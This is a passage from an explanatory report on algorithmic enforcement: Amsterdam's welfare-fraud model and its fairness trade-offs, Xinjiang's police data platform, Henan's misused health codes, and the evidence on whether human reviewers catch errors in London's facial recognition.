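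The team used only 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. It chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. If the model flagged an application, one employee would check whether it needed investigating, a second would investigate and a third would make the decision.

The city took less care with the training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

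#### Four ways to measure the same bias

The city tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 before using it on anyone. The results show why fairness is hard to define. These are the figures for the original model:

| Applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
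| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the four measures. The exception is the third measure, because flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistaken.

No adjustment could have made all four measures equal. The second and fourth are connected by a simple formula:

wrongly flagged share of all applicants = share who needed no investigation × wrongly flagged share of those people.

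The figures imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants in this data needed no investigation. As long as those percentages differ, a model can equalise the second measure or the fourth, but not both, unless it never flags anyone wrongly. Somebody has to make a value judgement about which one to equalise.

Amsterdam chose the standard that each group should carry the same burden of needless investigations. By that standard, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off than Dutch ones. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one to be wrongly flagged.

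The city also measured its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. They leaned the other way, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases where a non-Western applicant had made a serious error now counted for less, and cases where a non-Western applicant had done nothing wrong counted for more. The team did the reverse for Western applicants. The retrained model wrongly flagged the two groups about equally often. It also widened an existing gap between full-time parents and everyone else, but the city missed this because it had not looked at parenthood.

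#### What the pilot found

The corrected model also seemed better than the caseworkers, with a 20% improvement in accuracy in internal tests. Before the pilot results were in, the city claimed in its *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register that the model chose applications better than staff did and treated most groups more equally.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. According to the Pulitzer Center article, it flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were no more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

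A more positive project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, a local research platform, reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports says the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. If so, any claim that one did better has to rely on results from an earlier period.

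A model trained on data in which more than half the cases deserved investigation will tend to flag too many people in a population where few do. The city could have fixed this fairly easily by raising the score needed for a flag.

The reversal of the bias is harder to interpret, because the pilot may have been too small to show whether the model was biased against women. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half women and half men, and the model wrongly flagged one in ten. A 22% gap would then mean that it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men. Even if the model had no bias, chance would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model didn't discriminate, and wanted another 12 months of testing.

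The city official in charge of social affairs ended the project in November 2023 instead. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose own bias the city had measured but not corrected. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process and has postponed it several times. Stopping was still defensible, because the city had built the model to spare honest applicants and had no good evidence that it would.

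The strongest opposition had come from a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, who told the city in March 2022 to abandon the experiment. They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing everyone's personal data in this way. In response, the city removed some inputs, including age, but went ahead with the experiment.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected to the algorithm's purpose as well as its method. He asked why the city didn't build one to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. Such a model would also make mistakes and could miss some groups more than others, but a false positive would mean an unnecessary offer of help, which the person could ignore.

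## What could these systems do when the aim was to control a population?

The Dutch and Australian agencies were looking for people who had broken benefit rules, and their systems did the most harm when they accused people who hadn't. In Xinjiang, a region of western China, the authorities used similar methods to find people they considered politically unreliable. More accurate data would have helped few of the people they detained, because many had done what the records showed, such as taking a phone call from abroad, which no law forbade.

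About 26 million people live in Xinjiang. Some 45% are Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, and 42% are Han Chinese, according to OHCHR (2022), the UN human rights office. After riots in the regional capital in 2009 and a series of violent attacks, the government launched a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism in 2014. A few years later it was detaining huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in what it calls vocational education and training centres and its critics call political education camps. UN experts and activists put the number of detainees at a million or more, according to Reuters' *China attacks Western reporting on Xinjiang as 'pure fabrication'* (2019).

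Officials relied heavily on the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to decide whom to investigate. This police system combines data about individuals and sends officers the names of those it picks out. *China* (2018), an early report on the platform by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, traced it to police procurement notices from August 2016. The platform's supplier belongs to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor.

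### What a copy of the police app revealed

Officers use a phone app to communicate with the platform. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018 and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer it. Human Rights Watch published the results in 2019 in *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The researchers rebuilt many of the app's screens and read the source code for others, but they had no password and never connected to the police servers.

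The app is therefore strong evidence of what its designers wanted officers to collect and investigate, but it can't show how often officers did so or what the central computers calculated. An app can also contain code that does nothing. Human Rights Watch at first reported that the app used facial recognition from Face++, a Chinese company's product, then confirmed that this code didn't work and issued a correction.

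The platform took data from cameras in public places, some of which had facial recognition, and from "wifi sniffers", which recorded the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also drew on records of electricity use, parcel deliveries and visits to petrol stations, where drivers had to swipe their identity cards before filling up.

Officials collected the rest through the app, which prompted them to enter a person's height, blood type, car colour, religious and political status, bank account and relatives, and linked it to the person's national identity number. They gathered the information on the street, in the camps and in people's homes. From 2014 the government sent 200,000 officials to visit households regularly, and in December 2017 it sent more than a million to live with mainly rural families for a week. Families could not refuse. One woman, whose husband was in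 a centre at the time, told OHCHR that the visitors ate with her family and watched them all day.

### How an ordinary habit became a police task

Many of the triggers that Human Rights Watch found in the app were everyday events:

| What the platform noticed | Where the information came from | What the officer had to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A household used an "unusual" amount of electricity | Meter readings | Whether there was an innocent reason, such as building work |
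| Someone other than the registered owner bought petrol for a car | Number plate and identity card at the petrol station | Why the driver and owner differed |
| A phone went "off-grid" | The phone's location history | Why it had disappeared |
| Someone stayed abroad "too long" | Travel records | Where they went, why, and whom they knew there |
| A relative got a new phone number | Phone and family records | Why the relative needed it |

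The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and virtual private networks, which hide a user's online activity. It singled out 36 types of people for extra data collection. According to Human Rights Watch, they included people who had stopped using smartphones, didn't socialise with their neighbours, or had collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm".

Some of these criteria targeted Islam directly, but most didn't refer to religion or ethnicity. Chinese law didn't criminalize using WhatsApp or limit how long a citizen could stay abroad.

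Suppose a family's electricity use rises sharply. The sequence went roughly like this:

1. The platform classed the meter reading as unusual and sent an "investigative mission" to an officer's phone, with the dates and the reading.
2. The officer looked into the reason and chose one from a menu. The family might have bought new appliances or be renovating, or the person might be a farmer. Other options were tools with "no reasonable domestic use" and no explanation at all.
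3. The officer decided whether the police should investigate in depth, and if so had to give a reason.
4. The answers went back to the central system.

In other missions, the officer also had to record the person's vehicles, bank details, online accounts and family members, so each investigation could supply data for the next.

The app also classed people as "problematic" if a relative had moved away, left the country, become unreachable or registered a new phone number. If 1,000 people in a county registered new numbers and each had five relatives on file, the phone number rule alone could lead to up to 5,000 investigations.

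The officers were under surveillance too. The app recorded their location when they submitted information and scored them on how well they completed their tasks. Failure could be dangerous, particularly for officials from ethnic minorities, because the authorities running the campaign also detained officials they suspected of disloyalty.

### How checkpoints enforced the list

The platform could flag people who were just passing through a checkpoint. Some checkpoints had "data doors", which collected identifying codes from people's phones without their knowledge. When a phone, identity card or face matched someone of interest, the app alerted officers and displayed instructions. Its source code contained three options: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

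Human Rights Watch describes a man it calls Alim, who had spent several weeks in police detention for "disturbing social order". He moved around freely for a week after his release. Then an orange alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and police took him to a station. He protested that they had released him because he was innocent. The officers said the list changed every day and advised him to stay away from public places.

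The facial recognition system in the mall had identified Alim correctly. His problem was a restriction that nobody had told him about and that he had no way to appeal. On another occasion, an alarm went off at a checkpoint as he came back from a waterpark, and police told him that he needed permission to leave the city. The checkpoints effectively confined him to his home for the next few weeks, without anyone guarding him.

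This worked because checkpoints were so common. One person told OHCHR that a two-and-a-half-hour drive now took nine hours. Police reportedly checked members of ethnic minorities systematically, while other travellers went through "green channels".

### Mostly written conditions

Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the platform appeared to consist of "simple conditional statements", such as a rule to investigate a driver who is not the car's registered owner. This is data matching with a rule engine, the same basic technique that Robodebt used.

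Official documents leaked in 2019 support this. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) and 17 media partners published them as the China Cables. Four of the papers are short bulletins from June 2017 about the platform's daily use. In *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), the regional Communist Party body in charge of the crackdown reported that at least 4,122 people had opened and closed accounts with the same identity card three or more times since September 2015. *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) counts 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. An ordinary database query could produce either list.

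Another bulletin in the series, No. 14, tells local officials to treat people according to the "harmful weights" of their tags, the labels the platform attached to them. Several tags on one person raised the risk level and the severity of the response. This suggests a more elaborate method that gave each person a score, perhaps a simple sum of points. The main text doesn't explain whether officials chose the weights or a program learned them from past cases.

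CETC and the Xinjiang police also set up a research laboratory in 2017. Human Rights Watch took its grant topics as a sign that the police wanted to learn patterns of behaviour from phone and checkpoint data and predict what people would do. It is not known whether any of that research reached the platform. Most of the app's functions, apart from facial recognition, could run on databases and if/then rules.

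### One week in June 2017

The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) has the best figures for the platform's output. From 19 to 25 June 2017, the platform sent local authorities in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons".

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
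| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Officials could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Placed under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for in these totals | 419 | 2% |

Officials detained about two thirds of the people the platform flagged. For each person they held on criminal grounds, they sent more than twenty to a training centre. Rotterdam's fraud model, by comparison, led to about 1,000 investigations in a year.

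The bulletin has no category for people whom officers had cleared, although the 419 may include some. It treats failure to detain people as the problem to solve and lists the obstacles: people had moved away, phones and identity documents didn't match their users, some flagged people had died, and public officials and students were "difficult to handle". In a handwritten note, Zhu Hailun, a senior official, tells local Party leaders to intensify the checks and report back.

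These figures cover one week near the height of a campaign, in the part of Xinjiang where Uyghurs are most concentrated, so multiplying them by 52 would not give a reliable annual total. Some of the prefecture figures in the English translation don't add up to the totals. The bulletin records what local officials reported to superiors who wanted high numbers, so the officials had a reason to exaggerate.

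The document is probably genuine. Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that the leaked Chinese-language papers matched the official templates completely. OHCHR examined this leak and several others from Xinjiang. It judged a number of the documents highly likely to be authentic and could not verify the rest. It did not base a finding on any of the documents alone.

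### Who was on the Aksu list

The bulletin gives totals but no reasons for individual detentions. A spreadsheet from Aksu, one of the four prefectures, lists more than 2,000 people, with the date of each detention, the batch in which the platform picked the person out, and a short reason for the detention. An anonymous source sent it to Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, which passed it on. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses the list.

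The entry for "Ms. T" shows the connection most clearly. The platform had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" because she received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and the entry gives their length to the second. When researchers called the number, Ms. T's sister answered. She said that police had questioned Ms. T about her around the time of the detention, and that the two sisters had had no direct contact since.

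Other people were on the list because they had studied the Quran without permission, worn a veil, switched off their phones repeatedly or travelled outside Aksu. One woman was listed because she had visited Kashgar once and spent a night in Hotan, both in 2013. Some entries gave a person's youth as a reason for distrust.

Officials cited terrorism or extremism for only about 10% of the detainees, and accused none of them of committing or planning violence. About one in five of this group had allegedly downloaded or shared forbidden material. The rest were relatives of someone who had done so, or of someone already detained on such grounds.

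In one case, officials sent a man to a camp because "suspicion [of him] cannot be eliminated". Robodebt had also reversed the burden of proof, but a payslip could disprove a debt, while it is hard to imagine a document that would prove loyalty.

The idea of a false positive is also hard to apply here. Ms. T had received the calls, so the platform had applied its condition correctly. Her detention was plainly a mistake if the aim was to catch terrorists, but it was the intended result if the aim was to break contact between Uyghurs and their relatives abroad. An audit that measured only whether flags met the written criteria might have rated the platform very highly.

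Human Rights Watch checked the list against several other sources. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 names as close relatives, and two of the nearly 200 identity numbers appeared on a public court blacklist. Of 27 Chinese phone numbers, 14 led to accounts on the messaging app WeChat, most of which had photos, names or locations that suggested the owners were Uyghurs from Aksu. Human Rights Watch also searched for the court verdicts of 20 people with listed crimes and found none, though the public database is far from complete.

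The list comes from one part of one prefecture and includes only people whom officials detained. It is good evidence of the reasons officials recorded, but it doesn't show how many people in Aksu the platform flagged and officers then left alone.

### The Chinese government's explanation

The Chinese government describes its policy in Xinjiang as lawful counter-terrorism. It says that separatists and extremists carried out thousands of attacks between 1990 and 2016, and that from 2014 the authorities broke up 1,588 violent gangs, arrested 12,995 terrorists and seized 2,052 explosive devices. It also says there have been no terrorist incidents in the region since 2016. It describes the centres as "schools by nature" for people who had committed minor offences or come under extremist influence, and says all the trainees had graduated by the end of 2019.

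Days before the China Cables appeared, China's ambassador in London dismissed Western coverage of Xinjiang as "pure fabrication", according to Reuters. He was responding to an earlier leak to the New York Times.

Xinjiang had suffered real attacks, and any government would have tried to prevent more. But a fall in violence can't show that the platform's criteria identified dangerous people, because the authorities were locking up so many people that even a random selection might have included some future attackers. To defend the criteria, the government would need evidence that people who use a lot of electricity, or whose relatives have new phone numbers, are more likely to commit violence. OHCHR found no sign that the official lists of extremist behaviour, which included suddenly giving up alcohol, were based on such evidence.

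The claim that the centres were schools is also hard to accept. The government's own policy paper describes them as residential and states that a court or the authorities referred people to them. Former detainees told OHCHR that they had no lawyer and that officials gave them no alternative. Xinjiang did not add explicit provisions for the centres to its regulations until October 2018, about sixteen months after the week in which officials reported sending 15,683 people to "education and training".

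### What the platform did and what people did

A village policeman might know which of his neighbours prayed every day, but he was much less likely to know that one had received four calls from abroad or that another had filled up a cousin's car in the next town. The platform could find such details across whole prefectures and deliver them with a name and address. This let a limited number of officials notice far more, and let distant leaders direct those officials' attention.

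People did the rest of the work. Party leaders chose the goal, and somebody wrote the conditions and decided that a long trip abroad was suspicious. Officers visited the homes, police made the arrests, and staff ran the camps. The platform also couldn't have produced all the information it used. One man on the Aksu list was there partly because he had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s, which no sensor could have recorded.

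Officials could also detain people without the platform. One official who had worked with it told Human Rights Watch in mid-2019 that local arrest quotas began after the early stages of the campaign. To meet them, officers picked up drunks, people who argued with their neighbours and people they thought lazy, and accused them of extremism. The campaign would probably still have detained many people without the platform, but it would have missed some of those who came under suspicion only because of the data.

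The same official said that when the platform produced more tasks than his colleagues could handle, they began to ask leading questions, such as whether a villager had been working in his fields all week, and entered "yes". This is one person's account, but the leaked bulletin supports it, since the leadership complained there about "mediocre handling" of the checks. Hartzog and colleagues had argued for keeping some inefficiency in law enforcement, and here exhausted officials seem to have spared some people by doing their jobs badly. This protection depended on luck, and it was fragile because a government that can carry out the checks with less labor has less need of the officials.

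In most of the earlier cases, the obvious remedy was to have a person review the file before anything happened to the accused, but this protects people only if the reviewer is free to disagree. Officials in Xinjiang did evaluate the people the platform flagged, but they worked under quotas, applied the same criteria as the program and answered to the leaders who had set them. People had no independent court where they could contest a flag.

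### New uses and a second region

Once the data existed, officials found other uses for it. By 2018 and 2019 they were using the platform to vet applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes, and to choose model Party members. In Turpan, in eastern Xinjiang, they used it to select politically reliable people for a scheme that sent Uyghurs to work in factories elsewhere in China, often under coercion. The second-hand car trade was also connected to the platform so police could check buyers and sellers against their identity documents.

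The platform also seems to have spread beyond Xinjiang. A procurement document from January 2020, cited by Human Rights Watch, shows that CETC built a system of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, for 281 million yuan (about $43 million). Ningxia is east of Xinjiang and has China's highest concentration of Hui, another mostly Muslim minority. The document proves there was a contract, but not that police in Yinchuan used the system as police in Xinjiang did.

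### Red health codes for bank depositors

The Xinjiang platform took years to build and needed an enormous staff. In June 2022, five people in Zhengzhou, the capital of China's Henan province, restricted the movements of more than a thousand others using a system built for another purpose.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, everyone in China needed a health code on their phone to enter public places or use transport. A green code allowed entry, while a red code marked the holder as infected, possibly infected, or a close contact, and required them to quarantine.

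That April, four rural banks in Henan had shut down their online services, and depositors could not get their money out. Some travelled to Zhengzhou to withdraw it or to protest, and found that their codes had turned red. According to the China scholar Patricia Thornton, people arriving by train scanned the code at a station exit, saw their own codes change and could not leave.

At first, local staff reportedly blamed database errors, and the city's hotline told the state-run Global Times that the city had not issued the red codes and could not deal with them. The city's disciplinary authorities investigated after the story made national headlines. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports their finding that Feng Xianbin, who headed a department of the city's epidemic control centre, had decided with his deputy, Zhang Linlin, to issue the red codes. Feng and Zhang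 had two other officials and a manager at a city data company carry out the decision.

The five gave red codes to 1,317 bank customers, of whom 446 had already arrived in Henan. Many of the 871 elsewhere discovered the change when they scanned a Zhengzhou code from home. People without accounts were also affected. One depositor told Sixth Tone (*Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*) that the codes of four relatives registered in her household had turned red along with hers.

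The officials needed only a list of names and someone with permission to change a database, not a new rule or a newly trained model. From then on, every guard and ticket barrier that checked health codes enforced their decision, and the guards could not tell that these red codes had nothing to do with a virus. Arresting 1,317 people across several provinces would have required many police officers, and some of them might have questioned the arrests.

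Unlike the people on the Aksu list, the depositors could complain publicly. They posted screenshots, newspapers reported the story, and many of the codes went back to green within days. The authorities dismissed Feng, demoted Zhang and gave the other three lesser penalties, calling the affair a typical abuse of power. In Xinjiang the flags were official policy, and journalists could not campaign against them.

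The investigation's announcement did not explain how epidemic-control officials had obtained the customer records of four banks. Some depositors' codes turned red again that July. The provincial authority blamed a "switch of systems", according to Global Times' *Authority in C.China Henan cites 'switch of systems'*. After June, the depositors had little reason to believe this explanation, though it may well have been true.

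### Automatic fines in Moscow and dress rules in Iran

In the spring of 2020, Moscow required Covid-19 patients who were isolating at home to install an app called Social Monitoring, which tracked the phone's location and sent requests for selfies at unpredictable times. The system had a legitimate purpose, but a missed selfie could bring an automatic fine of 4,000 roubles, even if the patient had been asleep or too ill to respond. Like MiDAS in Michigan, the program treated a failure to respond as proof of a breach. Unlike Michigan, Moscow had also created the duty to reply, so the app could generate new offences by sending more requests.

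Iran has used phones and cameras to enforce the law that requires women to cover their hair. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in March 2025 that police and approved members of the public could use an app called Nazer to report a vehicle carrying an unveiled woman. They entered the number plate, place and time, and the registered owner received a text message warning that police could impound the car. The mission also described facial recognition at the entrance to a university in Tehran and drones used to monitor public places.

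Nazer relies on people to detect violations, the stage that a speed camera automates. It automates the link from a number plate to the car's owner, which puts pressure on someone who may not have been in the car. A taxi driver who could lose his vehicle has a strong reason to tell his passengers to cover their hair, whatever he thinks of the law.

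## Did human checks catch the machines' errors?

The police officer in Modesto rejected about a fifth of the red-light cases he reviewed. Baltimore was also supposed to check its tickets, but it sent one out for a stationary car. Having a person review a case is therefore weak evidence that a mistake will be caught.

To catch a machine's error and stop its consequences, a reviewer needs enough time to look, some information beyond the machine's own output, and the authority to overrule it. Officials in Xinjiang had no real authority to disagree, and the Dutch staff who checked high-scoring childcare applications couldn't see why the program had picked those applications. Robodebt and MiDAS had removed most of the human checking. Even a reviewer with time, information and authority may accept the machine's output without questioning it, a tendency known as automation bias.

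### Do people defer to machines?

Automation bias leads people to overlook problems that a machine doesn't flag and to follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports both errors in an experiment where students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events, while students whose aid failed to mention those events responded correctly to 59%. When the gauges contradicted the aid's advice, students followed the advice about 65% of the time.

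*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that were closer to the work of a benefits office than cockpit simulations are. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with information that contradicted it. In the first experiment, with 605 people, they were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, gave the same result, but participants followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither a greater inclination to follow the algorithm nor the stereotype effect. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually wary of discrimination.

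These results are only partly reassuring, because the experiments tested whether people defer more to a machine's advice than to a person's, and people can rely too heavily on both. The stereotype effect is also worrying for enforcement, because a reviewer who shares the machine's bias will tend to approve the flags that most need questioning.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) offers better evidence that people can catch a machine's errors. It describes a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a software fault made the system show wrong scores for some families. The staff didn't know about the fault, yet they followed the score less often when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations. They also had the caller's account and the family's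 records, so they could judge the risk themselves.

Earlier research cited in the same paper suggests that complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance, while having to answer for a decision reduces it. Knowledge of AI also matters. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an experiment on national security decisions with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course could therefore make reviewers trust a system more without making them better at checking it.

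In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the American researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He found that they assume people can oversee the algorithms reliably, but most of the research he reviewed suggested otherwise. He was more concerned that such policies make bad algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

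The Allegheny result shows that his pessimism isn't justified everywhere, but it supports his proposal, because nobody could have known that those staff would resist wrong scores without comparing how they responded to right and wrong ones.

### How rare errors become most of the alerts

Police facial recognition has the most detailed public record of people checking a machine. That record is easier to understand if you know that even a tiny error rate can produce mostly wrong alerts.

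Suppose cameras scan the faces of 1,000,000 people, 100 of whom are on a watchlist. The software correctly matches 90 of those 100, but it also wrongly matches a small share of the other 999,900.

| | False match rate of 0.1% | False match rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong alerts | About 1,000 | About 10 |
| Total alerts | About 1,090 | About 100 |
| Share of alerts that are right | About 8% | About 90% |

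At the higher rate, the software correctly raises no alert for 99.9% of passers-by who aren't on the list, but an officer who trusts an alert will still be wrong eleven times out of twelve because so few people in the crowd are on the list. If only ten people on the list had walked past and the software had matched nine of them, about half the alerts would have been wrong even at the lower rate.

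In an extreme example, a British Transport Police trial at London railway stations scanned more than 500,000 faces between February and July 2026 and produced one alert, which was false, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The false alert rate was about 0.0002% of faces scanned and 100% of alerts.

### London's early trials

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, tried out live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Two University of Essex academics sat in the control rooms for the last six trials and followed what happened to each alert. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, describe the process as follows:

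1. The software raised an alert when a passing face scored 0.55 or more for similarity to a watchlist photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Officers in a control room compared the two pictures and decided whether the match was credible.
3. If they thought it was, they radioed a description to officers on the street, who looked for the person.
4. The street officers asked for proof of identity, and could use a mobile fingerprint scanner if the person had none.

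| What happened to the 42 alerts | Number |
|---|---|
| Control room or street officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was right | 8 |

Nobody checked whether the 16 rejected matches were wrong. If they all were, officers caught 16 of 30 errors before anyone was stopped, so their review was useful but missed nearly half of the errors.

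Staff were also slow to reject the software's matches. They accepted the first seven alerts they could act on, and six of those were wrong. They first rejected one midway through the third trial the academics observed, when the software matched a passer-by to a much older woman. Briefings may have contributed to the delay. Officers heard at every briefing that an alert alone never proved a match, but at one early briefing they also heard that the technology was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

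Control room staff had to decide quickly, because a person who walks past a camera is soon out of sight. Sometimes they radioed a description to officers before they had decided whether the match was right, so as not to lose the person. Each time, officers tried to stop the person, even when the staff eventually decided against the match. In one Soho trial, an officer left the van and stopped a man while a colleague was concluding that the age difference ruled him out. The match turned out to be correct. But every other alert that day either went unconfirmed or seemed wrong to the officers, so the same haste would usually have led to a mistake.

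At the last trial, in Romford, street officers carried handheld devices that showed them the images directly, which the police meant as a second check on the control room. Street officers never rejected a match that the control room had accepted, but they often went after people whom it had rejected or was still discussing. Their judgment was decisive in at least five stops, and they were right in two and wrong in three. The devices also displayed possible matches below the 0.55 threshold, so street officers were seeing weaker evidence than the control room. When officers in the van disagreed among themselves, it became the practice to intervene.

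Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene". A second reviewer adds little protection if either reviewer can start a stop alone. Requiring both to agree would have spared at least three people in Romford from being stopped, but it would also have let one wanted person go, because the control room had wrongly rejected that match.

People comparing faces also could not have caught errors in the watchlist itself. The system correctly matched one man in Romford, but the courts had already dealt with his case and he was no longer wanted. Police had assembled the list by hand from several databases, and some of it was out of date.

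### Why the newer figures look so different

The Metropolitan Police attacked the study's findings when it came out, as the trade magazine Police Professional reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (2019). The force's own recent figures show a far lower error rate. Its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment from 6 January to 16 October. The rows add up to roughly 4.6 million faces and 2,900 alerts, and the force recorded only 17 of those alerts as confirmed errors. The totals are approximate because a few rows contain inconsistencies.

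| | Six trials, 2018–19 | January to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity needed for an alert | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Alerts | 42 | About 2,900 |
| Confirmed right | 8 | About 2,800 |
| Confirmed wrong | 14 | 17 |
| Not confirmed either way | 20 | About 50 |

Part of the contrast comes from the choice of measure. The well-known figure from the trials, that 81% of matches were wrong, is a share of alerts, with every unconfirmed match counted as wrong. The force prefers to divide false alerts by all the faces scanned, which gives a tiny percentage almost regardless of how good the alerts are, as the railway trial showed. The force also lists all of the roughly 50 unconfirmed alerts from 2026 as true. The improvement is still real, because even if all of those were wrong, about 98% of the alerts would have been right.

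The higher threshold probably explains much of it. Fussey and Murray give the scores for four of the six trials, including those for all eight correct matches. No wrong or doubtful alert at these four trials scored above 0.61, so a threshold of 0.64 would have prevented every false stop at them, but it would also have removed five of the eight correct matches. The software has changed since then, so a score of 0.64 may not mean quite the same thing now, but the trade-off remains. No one can tell from the public record how many people on the watchlist now walk past without triggering an alert.

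The software has almost certainly improved too. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, got strong results when it tested algorithms from NEC, the force's supplier, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

There is much less evidence that the human check has improved. Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reported that the system wrongly flagged ten people between September 2024 and September 2025, and that officers spoke to six of them. The other four were never stopped, though the article doesn't say whether an officer had rejected the match. At best, reviewers prevented four of the ten possible stops, a slightly smaller share than in the early trials. Ten cases are too few for a firm comparison, but most of the fall in wrongful stops seems to be due to the system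 producing fewer wrong alerts rather than to better human checking.

Checking alerts may even have become harder for officers. In 2026 about one alert in 170 was a confirmed error. With around ten alerts in a typical deployment, an officer might work at sixteen deployments in a row without seeing a false alert. It would usually be reasonable for that officer to trust the next alert, but doing so could mean missing the error when someone is wrongly flagged.

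BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved black people. The Metropolitan Police said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If the software treated everyone alike and 30% of them were black, chance would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 600 times. If half were black, it would happen about once in 18. The makeup of the watchlist also matters. Software tends to confuse people who look alike, so a list with many black people on it exposes black passers-by to more false matches.

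### Shaun Thompson and the High Court

Shaun Thompson, a black community worker who volunteers with young people in areas affected by violence, walked past the cameras near London Bridge in February 2024. The system matched him to a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him, questioned him and asked him to prove who he was. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

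Comparing the pictures again was unlikely to expose this mistake, since brothers often look alike. The officers needed other evidence, such as a name or an identity document. But by then it was up to Thompson to prove that he was somebody else. Officers at one of the Romford trials had likewise been able to arrest a man who refused a fingerprint check.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in court. They lost in April 2026, when two High Court judges held in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* that the policy adopted in September 2024 did not let officers use the cameras wherever and against whomever they liked. The policy allows the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be.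 It also sets criteria for the watchlist and requires senior officers to authorise each deployment. The Court of Appeal had ruled against police in South Wales in 2020 because their policy lacked clear criteria for who could go on a watchlist and where the cameras could be used.

The High Court ruling in favour of the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition settles who may order a deployment and on what grounds, but leaves open how well officers check an alert. The force's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, called the judgment "a significant and important victory for public safety" in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. But the court stressed that it was not judging the merits of the technology. The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate or brought a claim under the public sector equality duty. The judges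 refused to admit expert reports on how well the cameras worked and how much of London they could cover, because these were not relevant to the legal question. The ruling may not be final, as Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal was planned.

### Arrests after a face match

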